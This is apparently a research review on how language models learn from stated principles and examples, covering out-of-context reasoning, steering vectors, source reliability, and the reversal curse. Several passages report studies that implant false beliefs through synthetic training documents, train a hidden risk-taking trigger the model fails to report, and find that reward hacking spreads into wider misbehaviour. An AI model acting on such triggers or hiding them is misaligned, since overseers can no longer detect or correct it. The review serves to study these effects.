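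Meinke and Evans found no measurable effect of stated principles in one experiment. They trained GPT-3 on weather reports in which sunny and rainy years alternated, and added statements that contradicted the alternation for particular years. The models learned the alternation and continued it into unseen years. The average effect of the statements was −0.01 over four runs. In a similar experiment, statements about particular months had an effect equivalent to raising the chance of rain from 20% to 26%. Statements may have the least effect when the examples follow a very regular pattern, but four runs are too few to tell.

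These results do not necessarily all show that the model failed to believe the statements. A direct statement about Italy is better evidence about Italian teachers than any number of profiles from France. But the model's task was to continue a text that begins "Teacher from Italy:", and everything it knew about such texts came from the profiles. It could in principle accept the statement and still expect the profiles to keep to their pattern. This explanation works less well for the refusals, because the statements there were about how chatbots should answer.

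### Results from newer models

Statements can have a much larger effect when the examples match part of them. For *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictitious character who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. Afterwards, neither model discouraged friendships. The researchers then trained both models on question-and-answer pairs that showed only the duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Models trained on the same pairs but not on the documents never did this.

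Across both models and three such characters, the behaviour that the researchers had not trained appeared in 23% to 93% of test answers. When they trained Qwen on a neighbouring behaviour instead, such as a different teaching style, the rate was at most 10%, so the effect did not come from further training in general. Asking the document-trained model for the duck style in a prompt, without mentioning friendships, was enough to produce the unwanted advice in 45% of answers. The researchers also added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships too and recommends whisky. After training in the duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of test answers, although no document connected the style with whisky and the two were linked only through the advice against friendships.

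These percentages are not directly comparable with the small factors in *Tell, Don't Show*, because the pairs contained no counterexamples about friendship. Still, the model's earlier training as an assistant had presumably taught it not to turn people against their friends, and the documents helped to override that training. The documents did not identify the model as Ducky, but it seems to have treated the duck style as a sign of which character to play. Similarly, models in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) were trained on descriptions of a chatbot's behaviour, later practised that behaviour, and came to identify themselves as the chatbot. Real text about AI may have similar effects, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that natural levels of discussion about AI in the pretraining data affect how well a model is aligned.

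*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a negative result on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating at a task. Models that learn to do this in training tend to misbehave in unrelated ways as well. This spread largely disappeared when prompts during training presented the cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers tried to get the same effect by first training the model on documents that implanted this claim as a belief. The model professed the belief when asked directly, under hostile prompting and in debate, and it judged its own cheating more favourably. But the misbehaviour still spread, so the claim changed what the model learned from its cheating only when it was in the prompt.

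### Inferring a rule that nobody stated

A model can also do the reverse and infer a general claim from scattered examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and a place with a label such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance identified the place. After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city. When asked which of several dishes people eat there, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, it assigned 57% probability to the correct one.

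In another task, a model trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from simple functions such as x + 14 could often write the function's definition in code and compute inverses. It struggled with more complex functions and was only slightly better than the baseline at composing two of them. In a task about biased coins, the model had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine information from many training examples. The probabilities a model assigned showed which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. Performance was unreliable in absolute terms, especially when the data contained no name that the model could associate with what it had learned.

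When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the same examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, again without written reasoning, the model essentially failed on the cities and the coins. Training used far more examples, and the researchers had chosen tasks that would show the strengths of training. But going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped, so they conclude that the model probably formed the general claim during training rather than working it out from remembered examples when answering. Meinke and Evans had left this open as one of two possibilities for the effect of statements.

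Later experiments found inferences of this kind in many other settings. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several. Without being told what their training examples had in common, models trained on insecure code described the code they write as insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

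### One constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a very simple change to the network can be enough to produce generalisation this broad. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and repeated the tasks with cities and functions. They also trained it to consistently choose either risky or safe options, then tested whether it described itself accordingly.

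A network processes each token as a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer transforms in turn. Part of this transformation multiplies the activations x by a matrix of weights W. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common method that leaves W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. The output then changes from Wx to

Wx + BAx

The added term BAx generally differs from token to token. To measure how much, the researchers applied LoRA to a single layer and recorded the added vectors for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about naval history. They compared all 780 pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 or −1 if two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The absolute value was almost always close to 1, so training had added vectors along roughly the same direction v, whatever the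 text was about.

Adding a fixed vector to activations is an established way to control a model, known as steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes the steered layer as

h_next = Wh + b + mv

where h is the layer's input, b its bias (a constant that it always adds) and m the strength of the steering. Grouping the last two terms as (b + mv) shows that steering amounts to changing the bias. On this account, what looked like a new piece of reasoning in the weights is mostly a new constant.

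Wang and colleagues then tested whether the constant produces the behaviour. They extracted v from the fine-tuned model and added it to the original one, which reproduced part of the generalisation, though less reliably than LoRA. Next they trained only a vector, from scratch, adding it at the last token before the answer for the risk task and only at the code name for cities and functions. These vectors worked at least as well as LoRA. The vector for safe choices was partly readable. The vocabulary items closest to it included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, although "clarinet" was also in the top ten. The vector for Tokyo was not readable in this way, and retraining on the same function from a different random start gave a noticeably different vector.

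Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept and can use it, so training only has to find a direction that activates it. If "caution" already influences how the model chooses, advises and describes itself, activating it will change all three. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also used single vectors to recover behaviour that models had learned in fine-tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally, from experiments on 18 models, that adaptation draws out capacities the pretrained model already has. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers trained only the vectors for new symbols, on statements such as a < b and b < c. The models then mostly judged a < c and similar claims better than chance, but not consistently.

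This explanation may not apply to every case. Training LoRA on all layers of Gemma gave almost no generalisation on the cities and functions tasks, so the clean result depends partly on restricting training to one layer. That result shows that a constant vector can be enough, but not that GPT-4 learned one. More importantly for stated principles, none of the tasks trained the model on declarative statements, so these experiments don't show that the Pangolin descriptions or the sentences about Italian teachers work by adding a vector.

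### Two factored matrices

Huang and colleagues, who claim that sound and false inferences share a mechanism, offer an explanation of how the network links one fact to another. They trained five models on facts about fictitious people. For a fifth of the people, the data included both a fact and its implication, such as "Alice lives in Paris" and "Alice speaks French". For the rest, it included only the fact. They then asked the models for the missing implications, such as which language Raul speaks if he lives in Paris. In other versions the pairing was arbitrary, so that, for example, people who lived in a certain place all programmed in Java.

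The next table shows the average rank each model gave to the answer the pattern predicts, where 0 is the model's top choice. For the third column, the researchers paired each city with a wrong language, such as Paris with Japanese.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
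| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The models learned the real languages most easily, presumably because they already associated Paris with French. But several models also learned the arbitrary pairings well, with only four complete examples for each. Huang and colleagues call the resulting answers hallucinations, since living in a particular place is no reason to program in Java.

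To explain this, they analyse a network small enough for proofs, with a single attention layer, the component that lets a model combine information from different tokens. If the attention pattern is fixed, the network's score for an answer a, given a subject s and a relation r, is the sum of two entries in a matrix:

score(a | s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r), with W = W_O W_Vᵀ

The entries for "speaks" can favour languages over cities when the question is what Raul speaks, but they are the same for everyone. Any preference for French over Japanese must therefore come from Raul's own column. Training never includes a sentence about Raul's language, so it is not obvious why the French entry in his column should rise.

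It rises because the network stores W as a product of two matrices, W_O and W_V. Huang and colleagues prove that a network that trains one combined matrix can represent the same functions, but that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, leads the two networks to different solutions. Both solutions fit the training data and keep the matrix small, but by different measures. The combined network minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The factored network minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of the separate patterns in the matrix. The factored network therefore favours a matrix whose columns repeat one another.

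A simplified matrix shows the difference. Suppose that training has fixed three of the entries at 1 and left x free:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so minimizing it gives Raul no French. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), which is about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where Raul's column is the same as Alice's. The factored network therefore fills in the missing entry by making Raul resemble Alice, who also lives in Paris.

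For the full problem, Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the margin, the amount by which the predicted answer outscores any other:

margin ≥ min{ √(m_train / m_test), 1 }

Here m_train is the number of people per city whose language appears in training, and m_test is the number whose language doesn't. When m_test is three times m_train, the factored network's margin is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58, on a scale where every trained fact has a margin of at least 1. In the combined network, the margin between the right language and any other is 0. The researchers trained both networks with these proportions, and only the factored one answered the unseen questions correctly.

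The bound depends only on the two counts, not on whether the second column of facts follows from the first or merely accompanies it, so the theory predicts that the network will infer Java as readily as French. The larger models inferred Java less readily than predicted because they already had other knowledge. The proof also covers only a very small network with fixed attention, and Huang and colleagues leave extending it to deeper networks for future work.

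### Whether either mechanism applies a principle

A constant vector could implement some principles fairly well. If a model already uses a concept of deception when writing reviews, drawing charts and summarising manuals, then a vector that discourages deception would affect all of these tasks without anyone listing them. Later layers also combine the vector with the context, so its effect can vary. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector that made Gemma take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Like the LoRA version, the model failed to report afterwards that it had such a trigger.

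The almanac case is harder because discrediting the almanac should lower confidence in some claims much more than others and leave claims from other sources alone. A constant vector doesn't encode these distinctions, so it could produce them only if the rest of the network had kept some trace of which claims came from the almanac and how much they depended on it. The vector would then activate that information, but ordinary training does not preserve it in full.

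The factored matrices are limited in a different way, because they need cases in which both halves of a rule appear. If nobody in the data has both a city and a language, m_train is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. The same applies to a principle stated without examples. Yet Pangolin did sometimes answer in German after training on descriptions alone. Pretraining may have supplied the missing cases at a more general level. Stories and articles often describe someone as German and then show them speaking German, so a network could learn to link descriptions to matching behaviour and treat Pangolin as one more instance. That would also explain why demonstrations of other chatbots helped. This explanation is a conjecture, because Huang and colleagues did not study descriptions of this kind.

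Whether a model applies a principle seems to depend on which verdicts it reaches and what would change them, and a simple mechanism could get these right. People presumably also apply rules through associations between neurons, and nobody concludes that they don't really apply them. But a principle also rules out some inferences. If someone who understands why Raul probably speaks French learns that the programmers were in the sample by coincidence, they will stop inferring that he programs in Java but still infer that he speaks French. A network that has merely copied one person's column into another's has no way to distinguish the two inferences. A direct test would train a model on both pairings, add a statement that only one of them is a coincidence, and check whether the model gives up only that one.

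## Whether the principle comes before, with or after the material

In a test of that kind, the statement about the coincidence could come before the examples, alongside them or after them, and the timing changes what the model has to do. A reader who already knows that an almanac is unreliable, or who sees a warning printed on the page, can discount each claim on first reading it. A reader who finds out years later has to reconsider beliefs already formed. Strictly speaking, only this last case requires reinterpretation. In the other two, a model can get the right result by learning less from the bad source.

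### Learning in advance which source to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to absorb more from one source than from another. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

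The first stage contained definitions as well as questions with answers. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was one of two random strings, so it had no meaning before training. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the second always disagreed. For example, if a definition with the first tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

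The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. No questions accompanied them, so favouring one tag could not help the model predict its training text. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every definition had been true. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant" over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases. They name the effect implicit meta-learning because the model learned how to learn, though nobody designed the training algorithm to teach this.

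The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared in other model families, in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier.

However, the model learned only a crude form of trust. In the first stage it also absorbed some of the unreliable tag's definitions, and answered slightly worse than if it had seen no definition. In a variant of the experiment, the reliable tag's definitions were correct for 95% of its aliases and wrong for the rest. The model absorbed this tag's wrong definitions more than the other tag's correct ones, even though the answers in the training data contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones. A careful reader would have given those answers more weight than the source's reputation. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind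 an alias, definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, worked better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why, but on that test, at least, the first stage had not made the model trust the reliable tag more than an unfamiliar one.

### How earlier training could change later learning

Training changes the weights by following gradients. The gradient of a text's prediction error is the direction in weight space in which that error rises fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. If the step has size η and the text is a definition, the error on a related question changes by approximately

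change in question error ≈ −η × (gradient for the question · gradient for the definition)

Learning a definition also improves the model's answer to a question about it when the gradients of the definition and the question point the same way, but leaves the answer unchanged when they are perpendicular. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage moves the weights to a region where reliably tagged definitions have gradients aligned with those of their questions. During that stage, they measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients for definitions the model had not yet trained on, and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag.

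The cause of this alignment is less clear. Training on small batches of text is known to favour weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and this tendency weakens as the batches grow. Implicit meta-learning also weakened with larger batches and effectively vanished when a single batch held all the data. But larger batches made the model worse at everything, so the result does not establish that this tendency is the cause.

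Another hypothesis is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions with different tags in different places and learns to retrieve from only one of them. To look for signs of this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's activations as it answered questions about that alias. The classifier failed with the usual word order but succeeded when the definitions put the alias first and the tag second. A model can therefore favour a source without keeping a readable record of what it learned from that source, and would need such a record only to discount the source later.

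Training can also teach a model to treat text as true because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to treat anything inside a special tag as true, then put new false facts in the tag. Across 80 such facts, the trained models still maintained the false claim after two rebuttals in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The researchers also measured how strongly a model's internal activity marked a statement as false. In the trained models, the score for false statements was 0.31 to 0.34 outside the tag and no more than 0.01 inside it. The models had learned a general rule about a source and applied it to new claims, but their stored knowledge was intact and reappeared without the tag.

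### Descriptions learned before examples

Earlier training can also help a model interpret later examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin speaks German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put a few answers in one of these styles into the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. To answer correctly, the model had to use abduction, working backwards from the behaviour to a description it had seen only in training.

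GPT-4o succeeded with Pangolin, giving that name at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers. But it had already given that name 49% of the time without any examples, so the German answers reinforced its most common guess. It failed with the other two chatbots, and became less likely to name Axolotl after answers full of vowels. GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. The version that had first learned the descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a version that had not learned them took all seven. The version with the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often for a while. By the sixth round it did so less often than at the start, although its behaviour had become more like Axolotl's. The descriptions may have helped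 mainly at the beginning, or the later rounds may have made the model forget the name.

The researchers deliberately put the descriptions first, citing *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which studies how models get from a newly learned fact, such as where someone lives, to its implications. They concluded from it that facts should come before their implications in training. If that is right, a principle that comes after its instances is at a disadvantage even when the two don't conflict.

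### Principles stated in words beforehand

Pythia learned from thousands of examples, without being told, that one of the tags was unreliable, as GPT-3 did with TechNews and BusinessNews in the experiment by Berglund and colleagues. There is less evidence that stating the principle in words has the same effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage, so the model could rely only on its ordinary knowledge of English. It absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when asked directly who an alias was, but not when asked about the person's country or similar attributes.

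Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted false claims by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which means fine-tuning a model on many model-generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. One claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Before training one version of the model on these documents, they trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing SDF. It absorbed the false claims as readily as a model without that extra training.

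The blog post gave the model a reason to be wary of synthetic documents but did not identify them, so the model would have had to do that itself during training. It was capable of this, since the original Llama 3.3 70B rated most of the documents as highly synthetic when asked. Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, which did not affect how well the model adopted the claims. Unlike the random tags in the Pythia experiment, the institutions had no track record in the training data that a model could learn from, only their reputations.

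A source's reputation does affect whether a model accepts a claim in its prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that a false claim attributed to an expert or a reference work sways models far more often than the same claim from the user. So a model that can judge credibility when reading a prompt may not do so when learning from a document.

### Documents that carry their own warning

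Slocum and colleagues went further and put the warning in the documents themselves. They began each one with a notice that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. Another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

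The table summarises the results. "Egregious" claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge. The more plausible claims included false accounts of a golfer's career and of how Roman concrete repairs itself.

| Addition to each training text | Belief in egregious claims | Belief in more plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of falsehood, in documents | Reduced | Little or no change |
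| Notice that also lists the false parts, in documents | Reduced | Little or no change |
| Notice of falsehood, in chats | Reduced | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Prevented | Lower on one demanding test |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | Prevented | Prevented |

The warnings failed almost completely for the plausible claims. Under Bayes' rule, even 40,000 documents labelled as false should not raise confidence in their claims. The model could read the warnings, since it identified the notice and classified the text as false when Slocum and colleagues asked whether such a document was trustworthy.

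The chats that prevented belief instead opened with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer, which set out the false claims, labelled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. The training answers followed this instruction. When the researchers removed the system prompt for testing, the model answered as if it had never learned the claims.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend directs the changes in the weights to whatever part of the model handles role play, leaving the model's ordinary, truthful character unchanged. On this view, a model is safe from false training text if it has another persona that can change instead. The idea fits the results, but the experiment measured only the model's answers, so it can't show where in the network the changes took place.

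A simpler explanation is that the system prompt became a trigger, though this can't account for the whole result. The prompt was present in every training chat and missing from every test, so the model might have learned to assert the false claims only when the prompt was present. Slocum and colleagues use a similar effect elsewhere in the paper. They begin each document with a fixed marker that the model doesn't have to predict, which makes the model less likely to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. But models trained this way still treat the claim as true when asked about it without the marker. The warnings were also at the top of every training document and missing from the tests, and models trained with them still treated the claims as true in those tests.

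The system prompt may also have left the model with little to learn. Because it contained the false facts, the model could work out most of the training answers by reading, and training changes the weights only to the extent that predictions are wrong. Similarly, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues placed definitions directly before the questions, the model used them to answer but showed no implicit meta-learning. This explanation doesn't easily account for the longer warnings, which also summarised the false claims but failed to prevent belief. Perhaps much of a long document is still unpredictable after a summary, whereas a chat answer follows closely from the facts in its prompt. A useful control would keep the false facts in the system prompt but present them as true. If the model still didn't absorb them, that would suggest something other than pretending had protected it.

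The warnings may have failed because they hardly affect which words come next. Below the notice, the document continues exactly as it would if the claim were true, so recognising the falsehood does not help the model predict the text, which is what training rewards. An instruction to pretend does help, because it makes the assistant's false answers easier to predict. This would also explain why the random tags worked, since their reliability helped Pythia predict answers elsewhere in its training data. It does not explain why warnings worked for the egregious claims, unless the model's existing knowledge had already made those claims hard to absorb. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model ignores the warnings during training or understands them and absorbs the claims anyway.

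### Giving memorised material a new meaning

A principle that comes after the material has to act on what the model has already stored. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, show that later training can at least change how a model uses such material. They first made models memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Each of five relations, such as "mother" or "author", had its own token and 100 pairs. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about half of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested them on the other half.

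With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the average probability of the correct name for the untouched pairs rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the researchers used the question from training. With other wordings of the question, it rose from 0 to 0.17. Answers to unrelated questions did not change, so the model had not just learned to say the second name whenever it saw the first. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, though it had trained only on English questions. The same general pattern held in eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

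More thorough memorisation made the later change easier. The next table gives the share of correct answers for the "author" relation. The second phase lasted one epoch (one pass through the data), except in the last row, where it lasted eight.

| Epochs of memorisation | Pairs used in the second phase | Correct with the trained question | Correct with other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 38% | 35% |
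| 6 | 50 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% |

In the last row, one question about one pair gave meaning to the other 99. That meaning could also differ from the one the researchers first had in mind. When they trained a model on questions about who was abusing whom, it began to answer such questions with pairs it had memorised as mothers and children.

Wu and colleagues describe this as the model reinterpreting its memorised data, and the change does pass one test for reinterpretation, because it extends to items that the later training never mentions. But the model had no earlier interpretation of [X] to replace, and it learned the meaning from example questions rather than from a stated principle. Wu and colleagues also did not test how the new facts interact with conflicting knowledge. In their closest experiment, a model memorised the pairs with one meaningful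 question and was then trained on a different one. It learned the new question, but its performance on the old one fell considerably.

Facts that a model has memorised in ordinary prose can be much harder to retrieve. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models memorised the biographies of 100,000 people almost perfectly and then trained on questions about half of them. They correctly answered almost none of the questions about the other half, even when each person had appeared 1,350 times in pretraining. They did much better when the pretraining data included varied versions of each biography.

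*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) offers a theory that may reconcile the two results. It analyses a very small network and shows that fine-tuning can unlock facts that it does not revisit, provided that it covers enough of the templates, or forms of expression, through which the model first stored them. If N is the number of fine-tuning examples, K the number of times over that pretraining presents each fact and R the number of templates, the facts can remain out of reach when

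N × K is at most of the order of R

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, all the pairs for a relation share one token, so they in effect share a single template, and one example can be enough. Real claims from an almanac would be spread over many sentences and mixed with claims from elsewhere. A principle that discredits the almanac could affect those claims only through whatever they have in common inside the network, which may be very little.

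One thing they might have in common is when the model learned them. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages on different material and averaged its activations for the material from each stage. The averages lay along a straight line in the order of training, and the model could use this information. A model could perhaps apply a principle such as "distrust what you learned last", but this would single out the almanac only if the model had read it in a separate stage of training.

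### Discrediting a source afterwards

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on claims from a named source, discredited that source in later training, and then checked whether the model still believed the claims. The available evidence is indirect. Slocum and colleagues told models in the prompt that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. The prompt only slightly weakened beliefs implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF), but it did not say which claim was false or where it came from, so the models had no source to discount.

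Retracted scientific papers are a natural example of material that is discredited later. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers and asked whether they had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly answered no for 82% to 88% of the papers. In an earlier test, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 retracted or otherwise questionable studies 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Thelwall told Retraction Watch, in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, that ChatGPT had also reported some retracted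 findings as true. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a similar example from another model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, when chance would predict about half a paper, and they very rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted. Many of the wrong answers included a comment that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, so the models may have had information from training that they did not use. Still, most of these failures are at the lowest grade, repetition. If a model doesn't report that a paper was retracted and still treats the findings as sound, we learn little about whether it could apply the information. The order in which the models saw the papers and the retraction notices is also unknown, because pretraining usually mixes old text with new.

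A controlled test could reuse the aliases and tags but reverse the order of the stages. The model would first learn definitions with both tags, with no evidence of which tag was reliable. The researchers would then train it on questions about other aliases that reveal the reliable tag, or on a direct statement of which tag is reliable, before asking about the first set of aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found an equally strong effect when they mixed the two stages, but in a mixture some of the evidence about the tags comes early enough to affect how the model learns the definitions.

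The reversed order would also help to distinguish the two hypotheses. If reliability works only by aligning gradients, it affects only what the model learns next, so the old definitions should keep their influence. If the model instead learns which part of its memory to draw on, discrediting a tag should weaken every definition stored with it, including those learned before there was evidence that the tag was unreliable.

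## Why learned facts often fail to reach their consequences

When someone asks about the lighthouse, a model can discount the almanac's claim only if it recalls that the claim came from the almanac. Training text usually presents the source before the claim, with the almanac's name on the cover and its claims inside. Language models that have learned to recall one thing from another often can't do so in reverse.

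### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly after this training.

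| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Since a score of zero could hide partial learning, the researchers also compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name, given the description. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes. Changing the training settings, using a Llama model and training on a dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help either. But when the statement was in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse at least 96% of the facts.

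GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the child instead, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and kept only the pairs in which it had named the parent. OpenAI may also have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, though Llama models without any training as assistants were much better at naming the parent too.

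### Why the training objective allows it

A standard language model reads from left to right, so it gives a text of L tokens the probability

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Training on "A is B" therefore reinforces predicting B after A, but does not directly reinforce predicting A after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. The sentence about Barrington teaches the model to predict the film from her name. It also makes her name more likely at the start of a sentence, but the product does not include the probability of her name given the film.

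Bayes' rule does connect the two directions:

P(name | film) = P(film | name) × P(name) / P(film)

Suppose 1,000 directors are equally likely to have made the film, and training on a sentence about Barrington makes the film 1,000 times more likely to follow her name. This formula implies that the probability of her name given the film should rise from 0.1% to about 50%. But a network doesn't use the formula. It computes the answer to the reverse question in a separate run that starts from the film, and the training objective doesn't require the two runs to agree. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure as an inability to learn the same joint distribution when the tokens come in a different order.

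Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A so that it contains information about B. It would make sense for the update to change the representation of B as well, but the update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A at that moment.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very small network can learn a fact in one direction without learning the reverse. It uses the one-layer network in which Huang and colleagues had studied Raul and his languages. The network stores facts in a matrix with a column for each input and a row for each output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. The network's answer to who Bob's wife is depends on the entry in Bob's column and Alice's row, and if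 Bob has never been an input, the training data don't constrain his column. Ma and colleagues prove that the margin between Alice and any other candidate wife is then exactly 0.

### Having both names in the prompt

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same kind of celebrity facts and added four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. For open questions, the score is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's response. For multiple-choice questions, it is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 25%.

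| Order in training | Question format | Name given, description wanted | Description given, name wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Open | 94.4 | 2.7 |
| Name first | Multiple choice | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Open | 4.9 | 86.1 |
| Description first | Multiple choice | 28.1 | 31.4 |

A model that had learned each fact with the name before the description could hardly name anyone from a description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. With four names in the prompt, a model can do this using only the direction it has learned, by recalling the description that goes with each name and comparing it with the one given. The result therefore doesn't show that models understand that A and B are the same, although Lin and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. Lin and colleagues do seem right that the problem is recalling backwards.

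The lower half of the table supports this reading. A model trained on facts with the description first could name the person in an open question, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. When Lin and colleagues had several models write down the most relevant fact before choosing, at least 70% of those facts had a name as their subject, whichever order the training had used. A name is a poor starting point for recalling a fact learned description first. For example, one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed an underwater symphony, but the training text attributed it to Uriah Hawthorne, who was also among the options.

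### Fine-tuning compared with the prompt

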